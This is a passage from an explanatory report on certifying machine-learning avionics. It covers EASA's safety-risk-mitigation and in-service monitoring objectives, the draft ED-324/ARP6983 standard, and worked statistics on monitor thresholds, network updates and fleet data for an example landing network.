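The standard has limited authority over airliners because the committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft and says only that it may apply to some aspects of crewed ones. NASA and the FAA have funded research on the wider question. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) compares run time assurance with development assurance on the automatic landing function of a concept air taxi. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA does not use the surrounding system as grounds for lowering a learned component's assurance level.

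### What EASA lets a backup make up for

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has two objectives for safety risk mitigation. Under SRM-01, the applicant plans all the other work on the network, then decides whether an extra layer of protection is needed. The decision depends on how fully the applicant can explain the network and assure its training, and on any experience in service. The extra layer is more likely to be needed at a higher AI level or for a more critical function. Under SRM-02, the applicant provides the layer if one is needed, for example a monitor with a conventional backup.

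The layer can compensate only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance. For example, if the developer of the landing network cannot explain why it sometimes misplaces the runway in rain, the monitor and the radio beam may reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They do not make up for a safety assessment that omitted rain disturbing the camera and the pilot's view at the same time, or for gaps in information security and ethics.

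This restriction is logical because the safety assessment determines whether the backup is adequate. EASA wants the applicant to include the backup in that assessment and, where necessary, to set requirements for its independence from the network.

### The unfinished standard for machine learning

The main industry standard for learned components in aviation is still a draft. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and example uses due in June 2027.

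The target date for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) has already slipped. Slides from August 2025 listed a target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

According to those slides, the first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, at assurance levels no higher than C. The landing network could qualify if its worst outcome were classed as major. The scope excludes the self-adjusting networks on NASA's F-15 and agents trained by trial and reward. A second issue is meant to cover such agents. Human factors and information security are also outside the scope, so the standard will not include a method for testing whether pilots take over in time.

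Thresholds are central to the draft, and the slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The statistics are also manageable at level C. In the earlier example, a major outcome required only about 15 independent degradations without a miss, though a regulator would probably want more to cover different kinds of weather and runway.

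### Retesting after a network update

Updating the network can invalidate a threshold even if the new version is more accurate on average. Suppose an update makes the landing network better in clear weather but more variable overall, so that the standard deviation of the difference between its position estimate and the monitor's rises from 0.91 to 1.1 metres. With a 3-metre limit, false alarms rise from one check in 1,000 to about one in 160.

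How much the developer has to repeat depends on what each monitor uses:

- A monitor that uses the network's inner layers or its own uncertainty estimates needs new calibration, because the update changes both.
- The comparison with the radio beam can keep its software, but the developer should repeat the tests for missed degradations, because the new network may fail in new ways.
- The conventional system needs no retesting unless the new network can put the aircraft in states from which it has not been shown to recover.

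The developer also has to re-estimate the rate of dangerous degradations. If it rises from one approach in 10,000 to one in 2,000, five times as many go undetected even though the monitor catches the same share of them.

One aim of F3269-21 is to let developers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. An official quoted by AFRL says the X-62A team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, because the safety trips did not depend on the agent. This separation works best for limits on the aircraft's motion, but the landing network's most important threshold concerns the network's position error.

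### Monitoring the network in service

Under EASA's concept paper, organisations should keep assessing an AI system's safety once it is in use. Provision ORG-03 covers how they should do this: collect operational data, look for trends that could erode safety margins, and correct the problems they find.

Suppose 100 aircraft each fly five approaches a day with the landing network, for a total of 182,500 a year. If the network drops to a lower tier on one approach in 200, the airline will see an average of about 76 drops a month. A month with 110 would be almost four standard deviations above that average if the drops were independent. Because bad weather causes many drops at once, the airline should compare the count with those from other months of similar weather before attributing the increase to the network.

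Service data are much less useful for checking the miss rate. If one approach in 10,000 involved a dangerous degradation, the fleet would have about 18 a year and would take more than 160 years to accumulate 3,000. If the monitor missed one in 1,000 of these degradations, an undetected case would occur about once every 55 years, so several years without one would prove very little.

A missed degradation leaves no alarm in the records, so the airline can find one only by comparing the network's recorded positions with accurate satellite positions calculated after the flight. That comparison can also reveal near misses, such as errors that stayed just below 3 metres for a whole approach. Near misses are much more common than dangerous errors, so the airline can use them to detect a problem earlier.

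If the errors grow at one airport, the airline could restrict the network to advisory mode there while the developer investigates. The engineers would need to test any new threshold on recordings they did not use to choose it.
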